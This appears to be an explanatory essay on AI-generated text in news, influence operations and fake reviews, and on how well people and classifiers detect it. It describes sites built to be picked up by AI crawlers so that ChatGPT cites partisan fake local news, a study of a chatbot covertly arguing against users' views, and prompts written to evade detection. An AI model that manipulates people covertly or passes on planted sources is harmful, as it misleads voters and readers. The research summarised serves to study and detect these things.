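Real newspapers face the same economics. A local weather item with 300 readers doesn't earn enough to cover an hour of a reporter's time, but it easily earns the cent needed to generate the text. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram's detector on 186,000 articles that about 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The detector classified roughly 9% of them as partly or wholly generated. The share was higher at smaller local papers, at papers with certain owners, and on topics such as weather and technology.

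The team also looked at 45,000 opinion pieces from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. These were 6.4 times as likely to contain generated text as news articles from the same papers, and many of the flagged pieces carried the names of prominent public figures. This suggests that the generated text came from outside contributors, and editors may not have known about it. The researchers also read 100 flagged articles from across the sample and found only five that disclosed any use of AI.

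Pangram employees were among the researchers, so the newspaper result calls for the same caution as Spero's figure for Amazon reviews. It is more reliable, however, because the detector flagged a larger share of the articles than of the reviews. If the detector caught 90% of generated texts and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones, about nine in ten of the flagged articles would be generated, compared with two in three of the flagged reviews.

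These newspapers aren't content farms, since they employ reporters and humans write most of their articles. But Russell and colleagues' evidence suggests that legitimate outlets mostly don't disclose their use of AI, which weakens one of NewsGuard's distinctions, between farms that hide it and legitimate outlets that disclose it. On this evidence, legitimate outlets differ from farms in how much of their text is generated and how much of it is checked.

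### Publishing to change opinions

An influence operation is an organised and concealed effort, often by a state, to shift opinion in a target public. Its managers value views only if they change what somebody thinks, and a generated article is useful to them even if it earns no money. NewsGuard links 358 of the 3,006 content farms it has identified, about 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation whose websites look like local newspapers in the United States and Europe.

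On a fake news site that spreads disinformation, most of the generated articles are probably filler. A false story about a politician would look odd on its own, so the operator surrounds it with several hundred items on crime, football and the weather to make the site look like a newspaper. Before language models, operators had to copy the filler or have staff write it. Now they can generate a new "local paper" with a full archive in an afternoon.

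A fake newspaper is only the first stage in spreading a false story. NewsGuard traced one claim, that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine, to a content farm called CitizenWatchReport. Russian state media amplified the claim, and it then spread to large social media accounts in the United States. The website gives state media an apparently American report to repeat, and the social media accounts bring it to people who would never read Russian state media. By then, American readers may see no sign of where the claim started.

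NewsGuard doesn't tie CitizenWatchReport to Storm-1516. The site's owner may have had political aims or may only have wanted clicks. The motive hardly affects how a false story spreads later, since a state broadcaster can pick up one invented for profit as easily as one its own government commissioned, and a story made for money can then serve a political purpose.

John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow, ran a network with a plainer political aim. NDTV reported that his sites carried the story about Democrats, Donald Trump and the faked Obama recording. In 2024 NewsGuard counted 167 of his sites posing as local news outlets. It also tested ten leading chatbots on false narratives from the network, and the chatbots repeated them in about a third of their responses.

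Disguised local news is much older than chatbots, and Russia is not its only source. Shortly before the 2022 midterm elections, Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) described at least 51 sites with names like the Milwaukee Metro Times. They mixed aggregated local news and short pieces about sports teams with political stories heavily slanted towards Democrats. Journalists call partisan sites that pass as local news "pink slime". Columbia Journalism Review's *Pink slime network gets $1.6m election boost from PACs* found that three political action committees, groups that raise and spend money on elections, had paid at least $1.6 million to a conservative network of such sites. According to the article, that sum was extremely small next to the more than $9 billion that forecasters expected the whole election to cost.

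Readers tend to see through such sites over time. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Tow Center audience study*, some participants liked partisan local sites at first because they looked clean and professional, worked well on a phone and had no paywall. By the end, most had formed a negative impression. Their most common complaints were about things they noticed on repeat visits, such as a homepage that never changed. The study wasn't about generated text, but its findings suggest that a language model would help operators keep their homepages fresh, since an article costs a cent to generate. A missing sense of place, such as a newspaper name that no local would use, is harder to fix.

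### Chatbots as distributors

A reader who encounters such a site through a chatbot may never visit it. For NPR, Huo asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google search about candidates in late October 2026. One question was which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

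It belongs to a group of 37 sites, mostly promoting Democrats, that the security firm VisionHeight identified. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that NPR asked 37 questions (the match with the number of sites is a coincidence), once each. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its answers, and 17 of those cited a site posing as a local news outlet. Gemini cited none of the sites and declined to answer seven times. None of the sites appeared on the first page of Google search results in NPR's tests, although VisionHeight had seen one there in early October, ranked above the election reference site Ballotpedia.

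These sites all date from 15 September, and the operator registered all but one within eight minutes. The operator built them with chatbots in mind. The sites explicitly allow a long list of AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies. Many articles are written as questions and answers, and every site has a plain-text file listing its articles for language models, which most websites lack.

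It is less clear whether a model also wrote the articles. VisionHeight noted that the operator had posted them in large batches in September and October, and inferred that the operator may have used AI to fill out the material. NPR did not confirm this and could not find out who ran the sites. The campaign arm of the House Democrats denied involvement. By the terms used here, the Beacon is clearly deceptive about its source, but its articles are not obviously false and may or may not be generated. Most of the sites are openly partisan and link to material such as congressional voting records.

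The figure of about half comes from questions about races that the network covered, so it measures how often ChatGPT relied on these sites when they had relevant coverage, not how often voters in general would encounter them. NPR also asked each question only once, and a chatbot can answer the same question quite differently on another attempt. When NPR later ran one query five times, ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time, so that result at least was not a fluke. The state-level Wolverine State Report appeared in every answer about the five Michigan city council candidates it covered.

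NewsGuard audited a wider range of products in September 2026. Seven chatbots gave 168 answers to election questions, and 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site that resembled local news, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells source ratings, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its result is close to NPR's.

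NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test using 30 questions that NPR and NewsGuard researchers based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", according to the headline, though the AI summaries above some search results called for more caution. The chatbots appear to have done better than in NewsGuard's 2024 test, although the questions and products differed.

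A plausible reason for the contrast is that some subjects have more sources than others. A false story about a war soon attracts fact-checkers, and a chatbot that searches the web will find their work. Few reporters write about a city council candidate's views on affordability. If the Wolverine State Report has one of the only pages on the subject, a search tool that prefers detailed, relevant pages will tend to find it, and nothing on the page is false enough for a fact-checker to correct.

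### Whether generated propaganda persuades

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether generated propaganda convinces the people it reaches. The team took six English-language articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert Russian or Iranian campaigns. Each had a central claim, for example that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had hit civilians rather than terrorists. The team then gave GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, a sentence or two from each article that made its main point, along with three unrelated propaganda pieces as examples of style, and had it write new articles.

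More than 8,000 US adults took part in the experiment in December 2021. Of those who hadn't read an article on the subject, 24.4% agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4% of those who had read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who had read GPT-3's version. The generated articles, with no human editing, therefore achieved about five-sixths of the original effect (19.1 percentage points against 23.0). When a fluent English speaker improved the prompts or discarded weak outputs, GPT-3's articles became more persuasive, and under some conditions they matched the originals.

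These large effects probably overstate what happens outside the experiment. Participants read the whole article because the survey presented it to them, and they gave their opinion immediately afterwards. Most people don't have firm views on the subjects of these articles, which makes them easier to persuade, and no follow-up tested whether the effect lasted a week. The comparison between human and generated text is more reliable than the size of either effect, because both kinds of article benefited from the same conditions. The model tested is now several generations old.

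In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly, an American-looking news site with ties to Russia, which researchers at Clemson University had connected to Dougan. In September 2023, the site began using OpenAI's technology to rewrite stories from elsewhere. Its daily output rose to about 2.4 times the earlier level and covered a wider range of subjects. The team showed articles from before and after the change to 880 US adults, who found the later ones about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. Output and survey responses don't show whether more people read the site.

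A study of short messages, *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news* (2024), had a slightly different result. Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha showed 988 Americans 20 false statements about Covid-19, ten written by people and ten by GPT-4. Participants rated the generated statements as less accurate but were about equally willing to share both kinds. The comparison somewhat favoured the human statements, which came from fact-checking sites and an earlier study and so had already spread widely enough for somebody to notice them. GPT-4 was only asked to "write an incorrect statement about COVID-19". Belief and sharing were also only weakly correlated (0.16), so a less believable falsehood may spread just as far.

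Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. They gave three reasons. Producing more misinformation won't make people consume more of it, because there is already plenty and a small minority, who tend to seek it out, consume most of it. Better writing won't make much difference, because producers could already write convincingly when they wanted to. Tailoring messages to individuals won't make them much more persuasive, because there is little evidence that such targeting works and it is still difficult to get the messages to the right people.

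Later work mostly supports them on quality. GPT-3 came close to matching human propagandists, and DCWeekly's articles became no more persuasive when the site started using a model. Current models write far better than GPT-3, but they have limited room to improve on propaganda that is already competent. The gain is likely to be greatest for operators who write badly in the target language, as it was for sellers of fake reviews.

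The evidence on tailored persuasion is mixed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. That supports the sceptics, at least about hidden persuasion through a general assistant, although people may not have raised the policy often. But a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinion by 21 points, so language models can evidently change minds when people agree to argue with them. Readers can't argue with a news article, and few people would choose a long debate with a propagandist, so this result is little evidence about the effect of fake local papers. It still counts against any general claim that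 better tools don't matter.

Simon and colleagues' point about distribution has held up best. Brown Brothers Media could produce almost any number of articles, but its business seems to have depended on Google's feeds. DCWeekly's greater output does not show that it had a larger audience. The false claim about hotels in Ukraine needed state media and large social accounts to spread it.

The weakest part of their argument seems to be its account of demand. It rests on the observation that people who read misinformation have mostly gone looking for it, which was a fair description of partisan websites' readers in 2023. But the Michigan voter in NPR's test asked an ordinary question about affordability, and the chatbot chose the Kalamazoo Beacon as the source. Google Discover similarly chooses articles for readers who have asked for nothing in particular. If people increasingly get their news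 from such systems, a publisher can reach readers who don't want propaganda by getting the systems to select its articles. The Beacon did this with 16 articles, which a person could have written in a few days.

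## How well people can tell generated text from human writing

GPT-3's propaganda persuaded readers almost as well as the human originals did, but that experiment did not test whether readers could tell who had written an article. In studies that do, most people do little better than chance, on both reviews and news. The main exception is in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), where the joint verdicts of a handful of readers were almost never wrong.

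### Product reviews

The 50.8% figure given earlier comes from the most detailed test on reviews. Meng and colleagues first studied several thousand real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. In a random sample, reviews averaged 30 words and more than half contained a misspelling. The researchers then used these habits to write a prompt for ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model, in which they asked for casual language, varied lengths, some personal memories and about five mistakes in every ten reviews. The test used 25 of the resulting reviews and 25 real ones.

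The participants were 288 UK adults from a sample that matched the population by age, sex and ethnicity. They had to imagine working in Amazon's quality assurance department, label each of the 50 reviews as human or AI-generated, and rate their confidence in each label. The suggested time was about ten minutes, or 12 seconds a review.

Participants labeled 35.8% of the generated reviews and 34.2% of the human-written ones as generated. On a site where 20% of reviews are generated, a moderator with these rates would have a precision of 20.7%, compared with 20% for picking reviews at random.

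Participants' confidence averaged 67 out of 100, but the more confident ones were no more accurate than the rest. Accuracy rose slightly during the session, then levelled off near 51.5% after about 35 reviews. Younger participants were also slightly more accurate.

The star rating swayed participants most. The more stars a review gave, the fewer participants judged it to be human. The correlation between stars and correct judgments was −0.72 for real reviews and 0.75 for generated ones. Distrusting glowing praise and believing complaints is sensible in a market where sellers mostly buy five-star reviews, but it doesn't help people tell whether a model wrote the text. It leads them to doubt customers who really do love a product and to accept generated complaints. This would benefit anyone using a model to attack a competitor, as Lerman and colleagues suspect some firms on Trustpilot of doing.

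In *Genuine or Fake?* (Fröhnel, Santelmann and Zarnekow, 2025), 151 consumers made 906 judgments about whether reviews were generated and were right 53.2% of the time. They were especially poor at spotting negative generated reviews.

Kovács (2024) got much the same result with restaurant reviews a year earlier, in *The Turing test of online reviews*. He took Yelp reviews written in 2019, before chatbots could have written them, and had GPT-4 write similar reviews of the same restaurants. Participants in a pilot had recognised human reviews by their typos and words in capitals, so he told GPT-4 to include both. Such Science's *AI-Generated Reviews Fool Humans and Detectors, Threatening Trust in Online Platforms* reproduces some of the pairs. In one, the customer praised a diner's "krispy pancakes" and hash browns, and GPT-4 wrote that the children devour "the hashies".

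Participants correctly identified the source of the reviews about half the time, even though Kovács promised a bonus to anyone who got 16 of 20 right. Only 6 of 151 earned it, according to *AI Can Write a More Believable Restaurant Review Than a Human Can*, a Yale article that the Association of American Universities republished. A person who guesses has about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right, so guessing alone should have produced about one winner. It seems a few participants could tell the difference.

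In a second experiment, readers recognised human reviews about half the time but generated ones only about a third of the time. They were also more confident when they mistook a generated review for a human one. Kovács found that neither the length of the review nor the reader's expertise with AI made a difference.

These tests agree closely, but they have limits. In both Kovács's experiment and Meng's, a researcher had studied what makes reviews look human and told the model to copy it. A seller who types a one-line request will probably get something easier to spot. The 288 judges give a precise estimate for the reviews they saw, but the generated half of the set was only 25 texts, from one model, one prompt and one product category.

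### Chat models as judges

Meng and colleagues then tested seven chat models that ranked among the best in March 2025 on the same 50 reviews, including ChatGPT o1, which had written the fakes. Each model classified each review three times, and together they detected about 9% of the generated reviews. No model was right more than half the time. Grok-3 classified every review as real, and ChatGPT o1 detected its own reviews once in 75 attempts. DeepSeek-R1 made almost half of all the correct detections, but only because it flagged so many reviews. It also flagged 61% of the human reviews, and its overall accuracy was 38%. The models' average confidence was 86 out of 100.

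The models were also more likely to classify longer reviews as real, so their accuracy rose with length on real reviews and fell with length on generated ones.

The experiment does not fully support the paper's subtitle, which describes fake reviews as "Indistinguishable to Humans and Machines". The only machines tested were general-purpose chat models, prompted for a verdict with no training for the task. Meng and colleagues did not test a supervised classifier, which learns from labelled examples and has done much better on generated reviews.

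The result is now out of date even for chat models, at least on longer texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave 72 models the same simple prompt and asked who had written each document. GPT-4o, one of Meng's seven models, scored 55% on identifying who had worded the text, barely above chance. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 94%. In a larger test, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English.

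Those documents averaged 751 words and included news, student essays, fiction and academic peer reviews, but apparently no product reviews. A 30-word review of a frying pan provides far less evidence, so current models may well score below 97% on such text, though a fall to the 9% of early 2025 seems unlikely.

### News articles

According to Russell and colleagues, untrained readers were unreliable at identifying generated text in several studies from before ChatGPT, including OpenAI's 2020 paper introducing GPT-3. Training helped only a little, raising people's accuracy on GPT-3's output to about 55%, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon book reviews.

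Readers of that period often suspected real news as well as generated text. In *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News*, Tan, Plummer and Saenko (2020) used Grover, an early model that writes news, to produce articles from *New York Times* headlines and stories. People who read only the text caught 69% of the generated articles but also flagged 51% of the real ones. When the articles came with pictures and captions, accuracy among untrained readers was 46%. Showing people examples in which the text didn't fit the picture or caption, a mismatch readers can check for, raised it to 68%.

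Other early studies measured whether readers believed the text rather than whether they knew its source. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2022) found that people rated political messages by GPT models as credible as those by journalists. Many experiments on "fake news" mix up belief in a text with knowledge of its source.

The largest contest of this kind tested whether readers could identify false news. In *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) invited people at Penn State University to write false stories with chatbots, and 110 people submitted 252 stories. Another 84 people then each read nine of these and nine real news stories, without using the internet, and decided which were false. They correctly identified about 60% of the false stories.

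The figure isn't directly comparable with 50.8%, because a reader can reject a false story as implausible without knowing who wrote it. The organisers had also warned participants that some stories were false and had chosen the real stories because they were unusual. Participants dismissed many of the real ones. As with the glowing reviews, they probably caught some of the false stories through general suspicion.

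In the contest, the majority of human judges got 67% of the false local stories right, compared with 29% for GPT-4o, perhaps because people on a campus know what could plausibly happen there. But when the writers had revised a story by hand, for instance by replacing an invented name that sounded wrong, human judges caught only 38%. This comes from about a dozen stories, so it is only a hint that the operator of a fake local paper could make articles harder to detect by spending a few minutes editing each one.

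Newer experiments ask people to judge truth and source separately. Loth and colleagues showed people news fragments on a website and asked them to rate how likely each was to come from a machine and how likely it was to be true. The average source rating for each of the six models they used, including small ones that anyone can download, was near the midpoint of the scale. They concluded that people "cannot reliably tell" whether a fragment came from a machine.

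That conclusion is probably right, but the data support it only weakly. About 98% of the fragments were generated, so only about 50 of the 2,318 judgments can have concerned human writing. The reported counts are also inconsistent, because 1,054 participants reportedly rated at least five fragments each, which would make more than 5,000 judgments. *Can Humans Tell?* reports that people familiar with fake news were noticeably better at judging the source, but *Industrialized Deception* (2026), by the same three researchers, describes the link between familiarity and accuracy as negligible.

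In a related result that may rest on the same judgments, readers in *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) correctly identified the source of 58.6% of false generated news items but only 44.6% of true ones. They seem to have taken falsehood as a sign of machine writing, so accurate generated text more often passed as human. This helps fake local papers, whose filler is mostly accurate, and content farms that paraphrase real reporting.

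### The cues that mislead readers

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether profiles like those on job sites, dating sites and Airbnb were generated or written by a person. Accuracy in the three main experiments was 50 to 52%. Paying people for correct answers didn't help, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right. But participants agreed with one another slightly more often than they would have by chance. They evidently shared some ideas about what generated text looks like, and most of those ideas were wrong.

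The researchers compared the features that led people to call a profile generated with the features that generated profiles really had.

| Feature of the profile | What readers took it to mean | What it really indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | Generated | Generated |
| Repetition | Generated | Generated |
| Grammatical problems | Generated | Human |
| Long words or rare word pairs | Generated | Human |
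| First-person pronouns | Human | Neither |
| Family topics | Human | Neither |

A feature can help readers recognize generated text only if it is more common in one source than the other. A model trained on people's profiles uses "I" and mentions children about as often as people do, so relying on these features makes readers' judgments noisier. Grammatical problems are a worse cue because they mislead readers. Participants were 5% more likely to call a profile generated if it had such problems, although those profiles were 15% less likely to be generated.

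These mistakes cancelled out what people got right. Jakesch and colleagues asked a separate group of 1,300 people whether the profiles were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, but not who wrote them. Labeling a profile as generated if at least a third of its raters found it nonsensical or repetitive was correct 58.8% of the time. So people could see the useful signs, but gave too much weight to the useless ones when they had to name the source.

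Because readers make the same errors, their judgments can also be predicted and exploited. The team trained programs to predict which profiles people would judge to be human, then used them to choose among generated profiles. Readers judged 65.7% of the chosen profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of the human-written ones. Kovács used a simpler method. He noticed that readers took typos as a sign of human writing, so he had GPT-4 add some.

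The profiles came from models of the GPT-3 era. Nonsense and repetition are probably much rarer in the output of current models, so a reader who learned to look for them in 2022 would find that skill much less useful today. But ChatGPT and its competitors have stylistic habits that GPT-3 didn't have, and some readers have learned to recognize them.

### Readers who can tell

Russell and colleagues paid freelancers $2 an article to label 300 English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words as human-written or generated. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*. For each of these, a model wrote an article of similar length from the same title and subtitle. The freelancers also marked the passages they based each decision on and wrote a paragraph explaining it.

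Four of the readers seldom or never used language models, or didn't use them for writing. They caught 57% of the first batch of generated articles but also flagged just over half of the human ones, and they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. The other five regularly used models for writing tasks such as editing and copywriting. With no training or feedback, they caught 93% of the same generated articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. Over all five batches, the majority verdict of these five readers was wrong on one article out of 300.

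The later batches were meant to be harder. One used articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model several readers had never tried, and another used paraphrased text. For the last batch, the researchers turned the readers' explanations into a guidebook of giveaways and told OpenAI's o1-Pro to avoid them. The majority got all 60 articles in that batch right. Only one of the commercial detectors in the study did as well overall.

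The experienced readers' explanations show what they knew that Jakesch's participants didn't. They took grammatical mistakes as a sign of a human writer. They suspected particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word. They also noticed that reporters write "says" where a model writes "notes" or "explains", and that everyone a model quotes sounds the same. One noticed recurring names, and 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles mentioned somebody called Emily or Sarah.

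Individually, these readers were less reliable than their majority verdict. One relied heavily on informality, taking contractions and slang as signs of human writing. That reader's recall fell from above 86% to 17% on text from o1-Pro, which writes more casually, and to zero on the batch written to evade detection.

The study is also small. The researchers first noticed one reader who did almost perfectly, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. All four were also good, so the result wasn't simply due to selecting the best performers, but five people are too small a sample to show much about how common the skill is. Their results do show that the general claim that people can't tell generated text from human writing is false.

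Surveys of the research can easily miss people who are good at spotting generated text. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found accuracy clearly above chance in only 2 of 24 results on text. But Ramos based the margins of error on the number of judges, not the number of judgments. In one study, two raters were 97% and 99% accurate at identifying generated university application statements, and this method doesn't count them as clearly better than chance because there were only two.

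### Practice, length and voting

The two sets of results are compatible when differences in the readers and texts are taken into account. Meng and colleagues found that participants' reported familiarity with language models did not predict their accuracy. On a five-point scale from "never used" to "use professionally", average familiarity was about 2.0 for men and 1.6 for women. The sample probably contained few people who wrote with a model every day, so the study couldn't show much about them and doesn't necessarily contradict the freelancers' results.

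Daily use of ChatGPT is a form of training with feedback, since someone who edits its drafts for a living knows which sentences it wrote. Meng's participants read 50 reviews without learning which ones were generated, and they barely improved. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of passages of about 100 words and picked the human one. Half of them learned immediately whether they were right, and this group became more accurate and better at judging its own ability. The group without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most certain.

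Feedback did not help the people judging job profiles in Jakesch's experiments. The results may differ partly because GPT-4o has a more recognisable style than earlier models. The Czech task was also easier, because readers could compare two passages side by side and the researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes the model's output most predictable.

Generated text is easier to recognize when it is longer, because its telltale phrases are scattered. Suppose a model uses one such phrase every 200 words on average, at random. A text of *n* words then contains none with probability e^(−*n*/200), which is 72% for a 66-word review, the average length of Meng's generated ones, and 5% for a 600-word article. Even a reader who knows every phrase on the list would find none in most of the reviews. Length doesn't help a reader who doesn't know the list, however. In one study that Ramos reviewed,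 experienced surgeons read full academic manuscripts of about 2,500 words and were right about the author 54% of the time.

Voting then makes good readers look better still. If each of five readers independently misses a generated article with probability *e*, the majority misses it with probability

10*e*³(1 − *e*)² + 5*e*⁴(1 − *e*) + *e*⁵

The experienced readers missed 7.3% of the generated texts in the first batch, which gives a miss rate of about 0.35% for a majority vote. The vote is more accurate because the readers looked for different things, such as names or quotations, and so their mistakes were largely independent. For the same reason, the joint verdict hardly changed when one reader's accuracy collapsed on o1-Pro texts.

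Voting does not help ordinary shoppers spot generated reviews. If five people with the recall and false positive rate of Meng's participants voted on each review, the majority would catch 25% of the generated reviews, compared with 36% for one person, and would wrongly flag 22% of the human ones. If all five distrusted five-star reviews, as Meng's participants tended to, the majority would share that bias and wrongly flag honest reviews.

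Generated text is also easier to spot when the writer doesn't try to disguise it. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters looked for generated answers in an online survey, and 80% of the participants they suspected also failed the researchers' other checks. The researchers attributed the raters' success to respondents making no attempt at disguise. Many people who post generated reviews presumably don't disguise them either, so fakes on a real site may be easier to spot than those in Meng's test, although the site's readers haven't been told to look for them.

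No test described here gave short reviews to people who write with language models every day. Such people would probably score above 50.8% on reviews, but well below their accuracy on articles. Hiring them to check every review would hardly be practical for a large platform. At $2 per verdict, having five people read each of the 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews in Lerman's study would cost $138 million. Even at a tenth of that price, since reviews are short, the total would be nearly $14 million.

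## Why trained classifiers beat people on generated reviews

The readers who recognised generated articles had learned by practice. A supervised classifier learns the same way, from tens or hundreds of thousands of texts labelled human or generated. Once trained, it can check a review for a tiny fraction of a cent. Ordinary readers do badly on short reviews, and classifiers have usually done better, though how much better varies greatly between studies.

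### How a classifier learns

Training starts with two sets of texts, one written by people and one by a language model. Each text has a label *y*, which is 1 if the text is generated and 0 if a person wrote it.

A classifier trained to separate human from generated text will learn any difference between the two, including accidental ones. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from classifiers trained on GPT-2's output. With top-*k* sampling at *k* = 40, a model that has no opening words to continue always begins with one of the same 40 tokens. A classifier that read only the first two tokens of each text was therefore right about 90% of the time. When the researchers made each generated text begin with the first token of a human one, accuracy on two tokens fell to about 65%.

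Similarly, if the human-written reviews in the training data are mostly complaints and the generated ones mostly praise, the classifier will learn to flag praise, much as Meng's participants did. To avoid this, a careful developer matches the two sets by product, star rating and length.

The text then has to become numbers, and the simplest way is to count words. Suppose a classifier tracks only "easy", "highly" and "kinda". The review "Easy to use and highly accurate" becomes the counts 1, 1 and 0. Each word has a weight, which is positive if the word suggests generated text and negative if it suggests a human writer. The classifier multiplies each count *x* by its weight *w*, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

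*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …))

With weights of 0.6, 0.9 and −1.4 and a constant of −0.5, the total for this review is 1.0 and the score is 0.73, an estimated 73% chance that a model wrote the review.

The weights start out more or less arbitrary. Training improves them by reducing the *cross-entropy loss*, which measures how badly the scores fit the labels across *N* training texts:

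*L* = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) ln(1 − *p*ᵢ)]

For any given text, one of the two terms is zero, because *y* is either 1 or 0. A generated review with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, while one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most.

Suppose a real customer wrote "Easy to use and highly accurate". The loss on that review is −ln(1 − 0.73), or 1.31. To reduce the loss, the training program slightly adjusts each number that contributed to the mistake. With a step size of 0.1, the constant and the weights for "easy" and "highly" each fall by about 0.07, and the score drops from 0.73 to 0.69. The next review may raise these numbers again. After many passes through the data, the weights settle at values that reflect how much more common each word is in one pile than the other.

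To turn a score into a decision, the developer chooses a threshold, often 0.5, and the classifier flags every review that scores above it. If the developer raised the threshold to 0.9, the classifier would wrongly flag fewer human reviews but miss more generated ones.

Finally, the developer measures accuracy on a held-out test set, texts not used in training, because a classifier with enough weights can memorise its examples. Ippolito and colleagues trained each classifier on about 250,000 pairs of texts and set aside 5,000 more pairs for validation and testing. A held-out set like this comes from the same generator and the same sort of human writing as the training data, so it gives little idea of how the classifier would do on text from another model.

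### Word counts and fine-tuned models

Word counts don't record word order. "Not cheap, very good" and "Very cheap, not good" have identical counts but mean different things. Counting pairs and triples of words recovers some of the order, but a short review contains few of the millions of possible triples, and most of those will be missing from the training data.

Fine-tuning a language model avoids much of this difficulty. Google's BERT, from 2018, and RoBERTa, Facebook's improved version from 2019, learned language by filling in hidden words in a very large amount of text. They process a whole passage at once and represent each token as a list of several hundred numbers. Each layer of the network adjusts these numbers based on the surrounding words, so "light" ends up with different numbers in a review of a suitcase and a review of a lamp.

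To turn such a model into a detector, a developer adds a final layer that converts these numbers into a single score, then trains the whole network on the labelled reviews with the same cross-entropy loss. The model already has a good representation of English before this training starts, so the labelled examples only have to teach it which features of that representation separate generated reviews from human ones. Fine-tuning can therefore work with thousands of examples rather than billions of words.

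### Four contests on reviews

The first large comparison, *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems* (Yao, Viswanath and colleagues, 2017), used a generator that now looks primitive. It was a neural network trained on 617,000 five-star Yelp reviews to write new ones a character at a time. A second program changed the food words to suit the target, so that a review for a Japanese restaurant could be used for an Italian one. The team then surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each survey showed 20 reviews of one restaurant, up to five of them generated, and asked the worker to mark any that seemed fake.

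At the temperature that fooled people best, the workers caught 16.2% of the generated reviews, and 40.6% of the reviews they marked as generated really were. They marked few reviews, but they did better than chance, since only about one review in eight was generated and random marking would have been right about 12.5% of the time.

An existing type of classifier had lower precision than the workers. It used 77 measures, such as average word length and the share of adjectives, and was trained on reviews that Yelp had filtered out as suspicious, presumably written mostly by people. It caught 58% of the generated reviews at the highest temperature, but its precision was only 18%. Training it on generated reviews raised its F1 only to 0.55 at that temperature, even though half of the test reviews were generated.

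Yao and colleagues then built a better detector from two language models, one trained on generated reviews and one on real ones. Each model computes the probability of every character in a new review, given the characters before it. The detector flags the review if the model trained on generated reviews gives it the higher average probability. Recall was above 97% and precision above 98% at every temperature. Half the test reviews were generated, a higher share than in the workers' test, which raises precision. With the same error rates on the workers' test, the detector's precision would still be about 87%, compared with the workers' 40.6%. Trained on only 1,000 generated reviews, the detector still reached an F1 of 0.80.

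The researchers argue that a network of limited size can't retain every pattern in 304 million characters of reviews. The lost details cause small distortions in which characters follow which, and people choosing a restaurant wouldn't look for these. The comparison favours the detector, since it was trained on output from the same generator it was tested on, while the workers had seen no labelled examples. The next year, *Stay On-Topic* (2018) also found that people were poor at spotting generated reviews, as restaurant reviews written by a machine-translation model deceived even experienced, tech-savvy users.

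The contest was much closer in *Judge the Judges* (Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues, 2019), which used 12 text generators, all older than GPT-2, to imitate Amazon reviews of books, electronics and films. The study showed 3,600 reviews, half of them generated, to 900 Mechanical Turk workers, with five workers judging each review. All the reviews were put in lower case and had their rare words masked, to stop people relying on unusual words.

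Individual workers were right 66.6% of the time, and the majority vote of five workers was right 72.6% of the time. The best of seven classifiers, trained on the output of all 12 generators, was right 77.6% of the time on a larger set from the same source. It wrongly flagged about 20% of the human reviews, roughly the same share as individual workers, but caught 75% of the generated ones, compared with 54% for individual workers. This supports the claim that classifiers beat people, but the best classifier beat the majority vote by only five points, and the two weakest scored below it.

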